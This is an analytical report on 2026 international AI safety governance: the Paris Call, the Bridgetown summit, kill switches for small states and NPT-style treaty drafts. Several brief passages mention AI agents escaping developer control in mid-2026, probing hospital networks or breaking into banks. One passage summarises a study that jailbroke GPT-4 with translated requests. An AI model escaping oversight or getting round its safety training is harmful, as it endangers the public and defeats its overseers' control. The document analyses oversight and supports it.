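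The institution would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". For example, it might set a threshold at a model that can break into a power grid without human help. If a developer's tests, confirmed by outside evaluators, showed that a new model could do this, the institution would call a meeting of states, perhaps within days. The appeal does not specify what the states could decide, whether the developer must stop in the meantime, or who would pay for the verification. Still, the idea goes further than anything in the mandate of the UN's Global Dialogue.

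The leaders included two passages on fairness. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want every region to have access to evaluation. Access to evaluation is a form of capacity building that would help a regulator in Nairobi find out whether a model is dangerous, but it would not help the regulator obtain a model or the computers to run it on.

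The 22 leaders came from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. Most signatories are European, but they also include the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, the prime minister of Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa and Kazakhstan are also founding members of China's WAICO, so they evidently see no conflict between development under Chinese leadership and international control of the most advanced models. The United States, China, India and the United Kingdom were not on the first list. France was also missing, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, although it was about to chair the Council meeting on the same subject.

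### The Paris Call, clause by clause

About 50 people joined French President Emmanuel Macron for the meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the complete text. The signatories want to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions" from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over models. This is a considerable change from the declaration of the February 2025 summit, which France hosted and which left out both biological weapons and loss of control.

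The text has no legal force, so its verbs matter. A signatory that "commits" to something has at least made a promise that others can later ask about, while one that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something has only agreed that it is important.

| Subject | Who promises | Verb | Can outsiders check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common framework for evaluation and risk | everyone | "are committed to establishing" | only whether one appears, and there is no deadline |
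| Publication of test findings | everyone | "agree to publish" | yes, except for findings a signatory calls sensitive |
| Compliance with national safety standards | everyone | "commit to ensure" | yes, in countries that have such standards |
| Capabilities, limits and known risks | developers | "commit to disclose" | partly, since omissions are hard to see |
| Access for independent evaluators | developers | "commit", but "where appropriate" | hardly |
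| Shutdown mechanisms | developers | "commit to implement" | only with access to the company's systems |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | developers | "acknowledge" | nothing to check |
| Internal governance | developers | "are committed to working on" | hardly |
| Sharing of incident reports | everyone | "recognize the value" | nothing to check |
| Liability across borders | governments | "recognize the need" | nothing to check |
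| Channels for whistleblowers | governments | "commit to offer" | yes |

#### Evaluation

The most useful promise on evaluation is probably the public repository. Signatories agree to create it and to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests there in a standard format. It could also hold testing tools and protocols. A researcher in Accra could then compare two companies' results on the same test, which is hard to do today because companies choose their own methods. Anyone can check whether the repository exists, but the signatories did not set a date or a rule about what counts as sensitive, and a company has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing result sensitive.

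The sentence on outside evaluators commits developers to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These two qualifications are excessive because they allow a company that currently gives evaluators a week with a finished model to continue doing so.

Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This is the strictest language in the document, but its effect depends entirely on what those authorities require. In France, it repeats a duty that companies already have under the AI Act, while in a country with no standards for frontier models, it imposes no requirements.

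#### Shutdown

Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act mostly leaves out these stages, and the agents that caused trouble in mid-2026 escaped during them. If an agent in an internal exercise starts probing a hospital's network, the company should be able to shut it down.

Having such a mechanism does not oblige a company to use it. The signatories did not specify which dangers would require a shutdown or name anyone outside the company who could order one. The text refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul as groundwork, but does not repeat their promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. It also omits the condition Altman had put to the Security Council less than seven weeks earlier, that companies should first have strong evidence of safety.

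The mechanism works only for models that the company itself runs, so it does not cover copies of the open-weight models that Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests) and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not say how to do this.

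#### Incidents

The signatories of the Paris Call describe rapid alert systems as "essential" but commit to almost nothing on them. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing information promptly and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, but under the Paris Call, a developer whose agent breaks into a foreign health database has agreed only that sharing information promptly is valuable.

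The scope is better than the commitment. It includes "AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm, so a near miss would count. Aviation became much safer partly because crews report near misses. A similar definition would be worth including in a binding text.

#### Liability and whistleblowers

If an agent that escaped from a company in California emptied accounts at a bank in Freetown, the bank would need a court that will hear the case, a law that holds the developer responsible, and a way to collect the money. Governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to settle responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The same sentence adds a competitiveness goal, which is to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". The two goals can conflict, because a low cap on damages would give the developer more certainty by leaving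 the bank with very little compensation.

The only firm promise that governments make by themselves is to provide secure and confidential channels where employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Journalists can easily check whether a government has opened a channel, but protecting the whistleblowers who use it is harder. An engineer in San Francisco could write to an office in The Hague, but Dutch law would not stop an American employer from firing her, and the US government has not signed.

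### How much is about availability

Three passages after the opening sentence have some bearing on whether AI becomes available to more people. The signatories recognise that a network of government testing bodies can make evaluation methods and results more accessible "to countries across different regions". They want the repository to be open to the public. They also mention the benefits of open-weight models in the passage about the risks of those models.

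The first two give people access to knowledge about models. This is useful because a country that buys an AI system for its clinics needs to know how it fails. The signatories do not promise compute, money, training, lower prices or a model in any language. They expect "widespread adoption" to follow once people trust the technology, but trust alone would not let a school without electricity use it.

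The Finnish and Norwegian appeal was stronger on this point. In September, leaders asked governments to "ensure" that every region has access to scientific capacity and evaluation, whereas in November the signatories only recognised the role that a network "can play".

### Who signed, and who did not

The published lists of signatories differ because the text stayed open and more signatories joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the shorter list.

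| List | Governments | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian copy, 9 November | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | 10: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Dutch copy, 10 November | 9: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 9: the same, without Sakana AI |
| Macron's count, 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 AI leaders |

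The growth between the second and third rows may be smaller than it looks, because a country can supply more than one leader, as Finland did in September. The Canadian copy also lists four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The only other difference between the Canadian and Dutch copies is that the Dutch one adds "verification" to the areas that urgently need results. Neither version sets up a way to verify anything.

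*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The early signatories thus included two of the leading American developers, but not the government that regulates them or any Chinese company. A mechanism for sharing alerts would therefore not cover a good part of frontier AI development.

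Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control were also on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were missing, and Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The subject alone doesn't explain such a short list, because dozens of countries, including the Emirates, signed a separate French declaration about protecting children from AI in the same week (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). Some governments may have needed more time to consider a text with obligations for themselves, or may have disliked signing as equals with companies.

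Britain's decision to sign the Paris Call is consistent with one reason it gave for refusing the February 2025 declaration, because the Paris Call does address harder questions of national security, but Britain had a different prime minister by the time it signed.

### Does it lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French organisation that works on AI safety, said the Paris Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The criticism is accurate, because two companies could run the same test, find that their models give a novice substantial help with a pathogen, and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments.

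CeSIA had already set out its alternative in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a critique of the New Delhi summit. It favours an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. This body would set common red lines and check that developers respect them, because CeSIA expects states and companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. CeSIA also promotes the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a call for red lines with more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

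No signatory seems to have answered the criticism directly. The signatories could fairly argue that the Paris Call got governments and rival companies to agree on subjects the Paris and New Delhi declarations had avoided, particularly shutdown and whistleblowing. They could add that legislators have built on voluntary texts before, as California did with the companies' safety frameworks. But that defence works only if someone turns the text into law, and the signatories set no date to meet again or report on progress.

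Macron has raised the idea of making acceptance of the commitments a condition of market access. This would give Google and Meta a reason to sign, because neither could easily give up European customers. France shares a single market with 26 other countries, so it probably could not impose the condition alone, and the EU would have to legislate. The main additions to the AI Act would be shutdown mechanisms during internal use and the public repository. A company could accept the commitments as currently worded and change rather little, so the wording would have to be more exact before the condition was worth enforcing.

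It is also unclear how far France would press the point. Twenty-three days after the Paris Call, Macron met again with European industrialists who want to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

### The gatekeeping objection

The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, compared with mentions by five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a count of 135 leaders. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected what governments outside the main AI powers wanted, and their wishes differ a good deal.

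- Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He was worried that a few countries or companies would end up controlling access.
- Nigeria rejected an approach that starts from risk. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, and listed health care, education and farming among the things AI could transform.
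- India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed a right for each nation to shape its own ecosystem, with its own models and its own way of deploying them.
- Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported the UN's proposed capacity-building fund and brought up its cobalt, which the AI industry needs.
- South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in writing the rules, and also mentioned its minerals.
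- Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, which would be much stricter than either voluntary text.
- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance, because it gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create".

Dar's objection is about fairness between countries and Milei's is about freedom from government, so they need different answers. South Africa and Türkiye made these demands in the same week that they signed the Call for Control, and Kenya signed it too. Many governments want both control over frontier models and a share of what those models can do, so the disagreement is not simply between a cautious North and an impatient South.

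The worry about gatekeeping has precedents. Neither India nor Pakistan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep the weapons that all others renounce, and India has long called it discriminatory. More recently, American chip controls have let a few officials decide who may buy. Macron himself warned in June 2026 of a growing temptation to close AI models and turn them into "a power tool", according to the Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026).

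However, the objection has limited force as a criticism of the Paris Call. The signatories did not agree to slow anything down, and they promise to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise. India could accept that without giving up any control over its own models. These limited commitments make the text weak as a safety measure but easy to reconcile with sovereignty. The objection would be stronger against conditions on market access, because a developer in Bengaluru would have to accept rules that the Indian government had no part in writing.

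### Can a pace limit avoid it?

A pace limit would restrict how quickly developers may make the most advanced models more capable. Whether it keeps latecomers out depends on its terms. If a leading company trains its models with 100 times as much compute as a company in Karachi, and both quadruple their compute each year, the leader stays 100 times ahead. If a limit lets the largest training runs only double each year but leaves smaller runs unrestricted, the company in Karachi can keep quadrupling its compute. The ratio then halves each year, and the company catches up in a little under seven years, because 2^6.6 is about 100.

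A permanent cap that exempts existing models has the opposite effect. If no new model may be trained with more than 10^26 operations, but companies may keep existing models trained with 10^27, the leaders keep a tenfold advantage in training compute that nobody else is allowed to match. This is what Dar was warning about, and it could easily happen by accident, since negotiators often exempt whatever already exists to get agreement.

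A limit that meets his objection would need at least the following:

- It applies to any developer above a certain level, with no list of approved countries or companies.
- It covers models that companies keep for internal use. Otherwise the leaders could go on advancing in private while everyone else watched the public frontier stand still.
- Developers below the level need no licence.
- Companies without their own specialists can get tests at little or no cost when they approach the level. The Finnish and Norwegian request for trusted evaluation in every region would help here.
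- States without frontier companies have a vote on when to raise the level.

Two problems remain even then. Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If a model trained with 10^25 operations can eventually do what now takes 10^27, an authority worried about dangerous capabilities would have to lower the level, and latecomers would reach it sooner. The catch-up in the example also assumes that the company in Karachi can buy four times as many chips every year. If the US government refuses the export licence, even a fair pace limit will not help the company catch up.

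With these conditions, a pace limit could satisfy Pakistan, which objected to how a limit might work but did not reject the idea. India could probably accept it while its own models are below the level, but would have a harder decision once they got close. Nigeria is the difficult case because, if a better model for diagnosing malaria arrives two years later because developers slowed down, the delay harms Nigerian patients, however fair the procedure. Defenders of a limit would answer that countries with weak health systems would also suffer most from an engineered pandemic. Two governments could reasonably differ on how to weigh a fairly certain delay against an uncertain catastrophe.

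## The Bridgetown summit and the demands of small states

Nigeria's objection to slowing AI down implies that safety and access are competing goals. At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados hosted with the UN on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley rejected that view. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

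More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in the one-day meeting. According to Global Issues, the United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts too. The organisers kept military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

### Mottley's argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that AI built elsewhere can harm people in Barbados, which is hard to dispute after the escapes of mid-2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that a couple of places may develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere". He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most have no team.

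The next step in the argument, that a state cannot protect its people without the capacity to understand and regulate AI, is too strong as stated. Small states rarely run their own medicine trials. Caribbean regulators rely heavily on approvals from larger authorities, and this makes people in the region safer. Similarly, a developer that trains its model to refuse help with a pathogen protects Barbadians even if their government does nothing.

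But relying on others for protection works badly where local conditions differ, and an AI system depends on local language and law much more than a drug does. Someone in the country also has to notice when a system fails and have the power to withdraw it. A more defensible claim is that every state needs some capacity of its own and can rely on others for the rest.

The last step in the argument is that states get this capacity only through inclusion. Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Her argument about protection supports the ability to test AI but gives little support for the ability to build it, since a country can regulate cars without making any. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, made the narrower point in September that access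 to AI will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

Mottley is right that spending on local testing improves both safety and inclusion, but other trade-offs remain. For example, a ministry with four engineers has to choose between launching a new service and checking the last one. At the summit, Brad Smith of Microsoft said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A country that speeds up adoption before it can test AI systems takes the risk Mottley described.

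### The Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua also reports that participants wanted both stronger institutions to manage AI risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. By then 32 states had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, up from 20 in September.

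The most concrete proposal is for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. If 15 Caribbean states shared 500 H100s at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $15 million before buildings and electricity, and each state would get about 290,000 chip-hours a year. That is plenty for testing an open-weight model or adapting one to a local language. The pool would be too small to train a frontier model, since it would need about seven years to supply the 31 million chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

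Pooling works best when members need the chips at different times. In the Caribbean, several islands may want to run storm forecasts on the same afternoon, so members would have to agree in advance who goes first. They would also need a donor. Participants did not specify a quantity, a provider or a date, and the Call is not binding.

### Guterres's framework

António Guterres proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework at the same summit. It is separate from the Call to Action, and states have adopted neither. allAfrica lists six elements of the framework, each of which leaves negotiators with a difficult question.

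| Element | What states would have to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Shared safety measures | which models they cover |
| Common approaches to testing | who writes the tests, and in which languages |
| Clear safeguards and standards | how much risk is too much |
| Basic transparency requirements | whether companies must report near misses |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | who can make a developer open its systems |
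| Support so that every country can apply them | who pays |

Guterres gave two versions of the timetable. He called on states to "begin discussions", but also to develop the framework "within the next year" (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). The second version would give them until November 2027, which is little time. NIST, an American standards agency, took about 18 months to write a voluntary document of nearly the same name, and it did not have to satisfy 193 governments. Guterres's successor, whom states had not yet chosen, would have to see the framework through.

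Gill described the framework as something countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure, not as a treaty or regulation. A guidance document is easier to agree on, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory in California. This weakens the fifth element, which is probably the one Barbados needs most.

A reporter raised this weakness at the closing press conference, asking whether small states need enforceable rules. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-checking page, records that Guterres then discussed the UN climate conference in Antalya, which had collapsed the day before. He blamed the collapse on pressure on governments from the fossil fuel industry. AI companies could lobby in the same way, and a voluntary framework would give governments little protection against such pressure.

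### Models in other languages

The UN's Scientific Panel released a thematic brief on capacity building on the eve of the summit. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found substantial performance gaps in many under-represented languages, and found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. allAfrica adds that the affected languages range from African ones to Caribbean creoles, and that over 1,000 of them already have the necessary foundations, presumably resources such as texts, recordings and dictionaries.

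The cause is mostly the training data. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have far fewer than their number of speakers would suggest. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* points out that benchmarks also under-represent these languages, so a developer may release a model without knowing how badly it performs in them.

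Safety training has the same bias towards English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into other languages with a public tool. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in Zulu and to fewer than 1 per cent in English. Newer models are probably better, but the experiment supports Mottley more strongly than her own argument does. An attacker in London can use the same translation tool, so a weakness in Zulu also endangers people who don't speak it.

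Local testing need not be expensive. Suppose Barbados's health ministry wants an assistant that answers questions about medicines in Bajan, the island's English-based creole.

1. Staff collect 400 questions that patients have really asked. Native speakers write each one in Bajan and in standard English, and a pharmacist supplies the correct answers.
2. Testers put all 800 versions to the model, and two people mark each reply.
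3. Say the model gets 90 per cent right in English and 78 per cent in Bajan. With 400 questions the gap is 12 points, give or take about 5, so it is almost certainly real. With 40 questions the margin would be about 16 points, and the ministry could not tell.
4. Testers then try a set of harmful requests in both languages, such as how to obtain a dangerous dose.
5. After launch they repeat the test every month, because the supplier may update the model at any time.

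If each question takes 15 minutes to prepare and each marker spends three minutes on a reply, steps 1 to 3 take 180 hours, or less than five weeks for one person. The ministry needs native speakers and a pharmacist far more than it needs processors. This is consistent with the Panel's view that compute is only part of capacity, and that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. A test like this would not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control, so Barbados would still depend on specialists elsewhere for that.

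### A bank failure on a small island

Testing a model is of little use to a government that cannot act on the result. According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed on stage that a frontier laboratory should pay for the damage when one of its agents breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that Barbados needs a "kill switch", a way to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She added that a buyer's ability to say "that's it. No more" has to be "a condition of the sale".

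On a hypothetical island of 300,000 people, the largest bank processes payments with an American company's AI agent, which runs on the company's servers. After an update one Friday, the agent starts sending 2 per cent of payments to the wrong accounts. The bank handles $10 million a day, so customers lose $200,000 a day.

The bank can cut its own connection within minutes and hardly needs a new right to do so. Whether it should depends on how many payments its staff can process by hand. Assume that each dollar of delayed payments costs customers 3 cents a day. If staff can process 70 per cent of payments, the remaining $3 million is late and the delay costs $90,000, so cutting off the agent is clearly better. If the bank has dismissed those staff and can process only 10 per cent by hand, $9 million is late and the delay costs $270,000. That is more than the fault costs, so nobody would want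 to cut off the agent.

Several parties could hold a switch, and each would stop something different.

| Holder | What it can stop | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank | its own use of the agent | a contract that allows suspension without penalty, and a manual fallback |
| The central bank | use of the agent by every bank it licenses | a law or licence condition |
| The supplier | the agent itself, including tasks under way | a contractual duty to act on an order within minutes |
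| The supplier's home government | the model everywhere the supplier runs it | a domestic law |

The central bank is probably the best body to hold the power to order a shutdown. A commercial bank may delay because it fears a run on deposits, and it cannot see whether its competitors have the same fault. A prime minister with a general shutdown power could use it to silence a chatbot before an election. The law could reduce that danger by limiting each order to a few days and to a named system in a licensed company, subject to court review.

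The contract should require the supplier to stop the agent when either the bank or the central bank says so, hand over its logs, and help the bank move to another system. The central bank would have to make these terms a condition of the bank's licence, because a bank in a hurry would otherwise sign whatever the supplier offered.

Compensation for the damage needs separate terms, since cloud contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the fault lasts 15 days, customers lose $3 million. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $300,000 a year for the agent could recover at most a tenth of that loss. The island's courts might set the cap aside, but the supplier has no assets there to seize. The central bank could therefore require the supplier to post a bond before any licensed bank may use its agent.

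### What the supplier would object to

The most serious objection is technical. A sudden stop could do more damage than the fault, because an agent that stops halfway through a batch of transfers may have taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another. The answer is to specify and rehearse an orderly stop, in which the agent accepts no new payments and the bank completes or reverses the open ones.

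The supplier may also say that the bank set the agent up badly and should bear the loss. Sometimes that will be true, which is why the logs matter. The supplier could add that no insurer will cover losses many times larger than the fees. A cap of perhaps ten times the annual fee, with no cap for gross negligence, would be a reasonable compromise, although it would not cover customers' full losses after a disaster.

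A complaint that a right to leave is unworkable would be much less convincing. Since January 2025, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance has required banks to have termination rights and exit plans for their important technology suppliers. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, now due in December 2027, also call for a stop button or something similar. An American company that accepts such terms in Frankfurt could also accept them in Bridgetown, though it may not think it worth the effort.

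### Buying as a region

Barbados has about 280,000 people. If its government and banks together spent $5 million a year with a supplier whose revenue is $50 billion, they would account for 0.01 per cent of that revenue, so the supplier could refuse their terms and lose very little. Macron also wants to attach conditions to market access, but France belongs to a market of about 450 million consumers.

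Small states have one form of leverage that does not depend on size. A central bank can forbid the banks it regulates to use any AI agent without a cut-off, even though it has no authority over a laboratory in California. Canadian banks own a good part of Caribbean banking, so the supplier might have to justify the missing cut-off to a large customer in Toronto. The risk is that the Canadian bank withholds the service from the island instead.

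CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, has 15 full members. If they bought together and spent 20 times as much as Barbados, they would provide only 0.2 per cent of the supplier's revenue. That might persuade the supplier to set up a regional sales team and negotiate a contract, but the members could not dictate terms. A stronger reason to buy jointly is to share costs. If lawyers, testers and a round-the-clock contact point cost $1.5 million a year, each member would pay $100,000, and a supplier would deal with one set of terms instead of 15.

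The region has precedents for joint arrangements. Eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since the 1980s, at considerably lower prices than they had paid separately. Eight of them, not including Barbados, also share a central bank, which could hold the switch for all eight. Tests would be harder to share, because how a system performs in Bajan is a poor guide to how it performs in Haitian Creole or Surinamese Dutch.

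Verum Signal notes that CARICOM's leaders have agreed to set up a commission on AI, which Mottley said would advise on a regional approach. The commission has no mandate to buy anything, but drafting model contract terms would be a sensible first task.

A joint contract would not help if an agent that nobody in Barbados bought broke into a Barbadian bank, the case described in the first question to Mottley. There would be no sale to attach a condition to. The bank could disconnect its systems, but only the developer or its government could stop the agent at its source. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American lawmakers proposed a law in July that would let their government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public. Barbados would benefit from such a law only if Washington were willing to use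 it for a foreign bank.

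## Proposed treaties that trade restraint for access

Barbados would depend on Washington's goodwill for any benefit from an American shutdown law. A treaty could turn such favours into duties and offer states something in return for accepting limits on AI. Researchers have drafted several treaties of this kind, drawing mostly on the example of nuclear weapons. No government appears to be negotiating any of them.

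### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, divided into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

| Article | Promise | Record |
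| --- | --- | --- |
| I | nuclear-weapon states will not transfer weapons or help others to make them | mostly good |
| II | non-nuclear states will not make or acquire them | good, with a few serious exceptions |
| III | non-nuclear states accept inspection, and nobody exports nuclear material to them without it | good since reforms in the 1990s |
| IV | every member may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those who can will help | mixed |
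| VI | all members will negotiate in good faith on disarmament | poor |

Non-nuclear members have largely kept their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991. Inspection worked less well at first. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited only the sites it had declared. The agency later wrote a stricter protocol, but members may decline it.

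Civilian reactors can also supply a weapons programme, which complicated the promise of access. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted exports of the most sensitive technology, even to treaty members in good standing. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule on inspections. This gave India access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, although other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get that access.

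The bigger complaint is the failure to disarm. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Non-nuclear members lost much of their leverage in 1995, when the NPT came up for renewal and they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

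Much of the resentment over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes from the wording of its promises. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and inspectors check that they comply, while nuclear-weapon states promise to "pursue negotiations" on disarmament, with no deadline or inspections. An AI treaty would repeat this mistake if it required states that are behind in AI to stop at once but let the leading states share access later.

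### Samples for vaccines

Health negotiators have tried to quantify what each side gets. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that few Indonesians would receive. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, contains an exchange meant to keep countries from withholding samples again.

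Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

The agreement is not yet in force. Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, which the Assembly wanted by May 2026. Countries can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must then ratify it. The percentages will bind only manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO.

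This is still much more exact than Article VI of the NPT. But the exchange depends on a country with a new virus having something that manufacturers need, at least until someone publishes the genetic sequence. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020 from a published sequence, without a sample. Countries without frontier AI have less to bargain with, because leading developers can train their next models without the cooperation of a country such as Togo. Some of these countries do have minerals, cheap electricity or a large market, and almost any of them could host a data centre that doesn't comply with other countries' rules.

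### Three drafts for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers may continue development unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let only states with certified safety rules import the best chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

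| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | a level of training compute, still to be set | import of advanced chips in large quantities | 10^22 operations for approval, 10^24 for a ban |
| Main duties | audits during training; a pause if risk is unacceptable | national safety rules; no chip exports to states without them | no training above the ban; chips in monitored sites; limits on research |
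| Who checks | government safety institutes and inspectors | an International AI Agency | a technical body, plus the United States and China |
| After a breach | the state must pause the model | loss of chip imports | sanctions, loss of hardware, military action as a last resort |
| For states without frontier AI | nothing specific | the right to buy chips; help with skills and compute | permission to buy chips and use existing AI |

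#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, and test any model above it during training. Private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes were not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the government would have to ensure that the developer paused. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military models too, which the UN Dialogue, WAICO and the Council of Europe convention all leave out. They think it can work only if the United States and China join.

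They do not choose a number for the threshold, and the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate, fairly optimistically, that 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours. That would cost $7,000 if renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour. On the same assumptions, a run at the lowest proposed threshold would cost $700 and a run at the highest would cost $7 million. Real projects cost more because they include staff, data and failed attempts. A threshold of 10^21 would bring graduate students under the treaty, while 10^25 would limit it to a few dozen companies at most.

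Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but the provisions they recommend include neither. Under those provisions, a country like Kenya would have few duties, mainly to make its cloud companies report on their customers, and would gain some protection. It would have no say over the threshold or what counts as unacceptable risk unless it had its own safety institute. The review mentions a proposal for regional institutes, which would be an obvious addition.

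#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal is based on Article III of the NPT, with chips in place of nuclear material. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and check that states apply them. Suppose Indonesia wants 100,000 advanced chips for a national data centre. It would pass a law on frontier training runs, register every chip and let the agency audit its records. Once the agency had certified Indonesia, suppliers could sell it the chips. If Indonesia later stopped enforcing the law, suppliers would stop selling to it, and its existing chips would be outdated within a few years.

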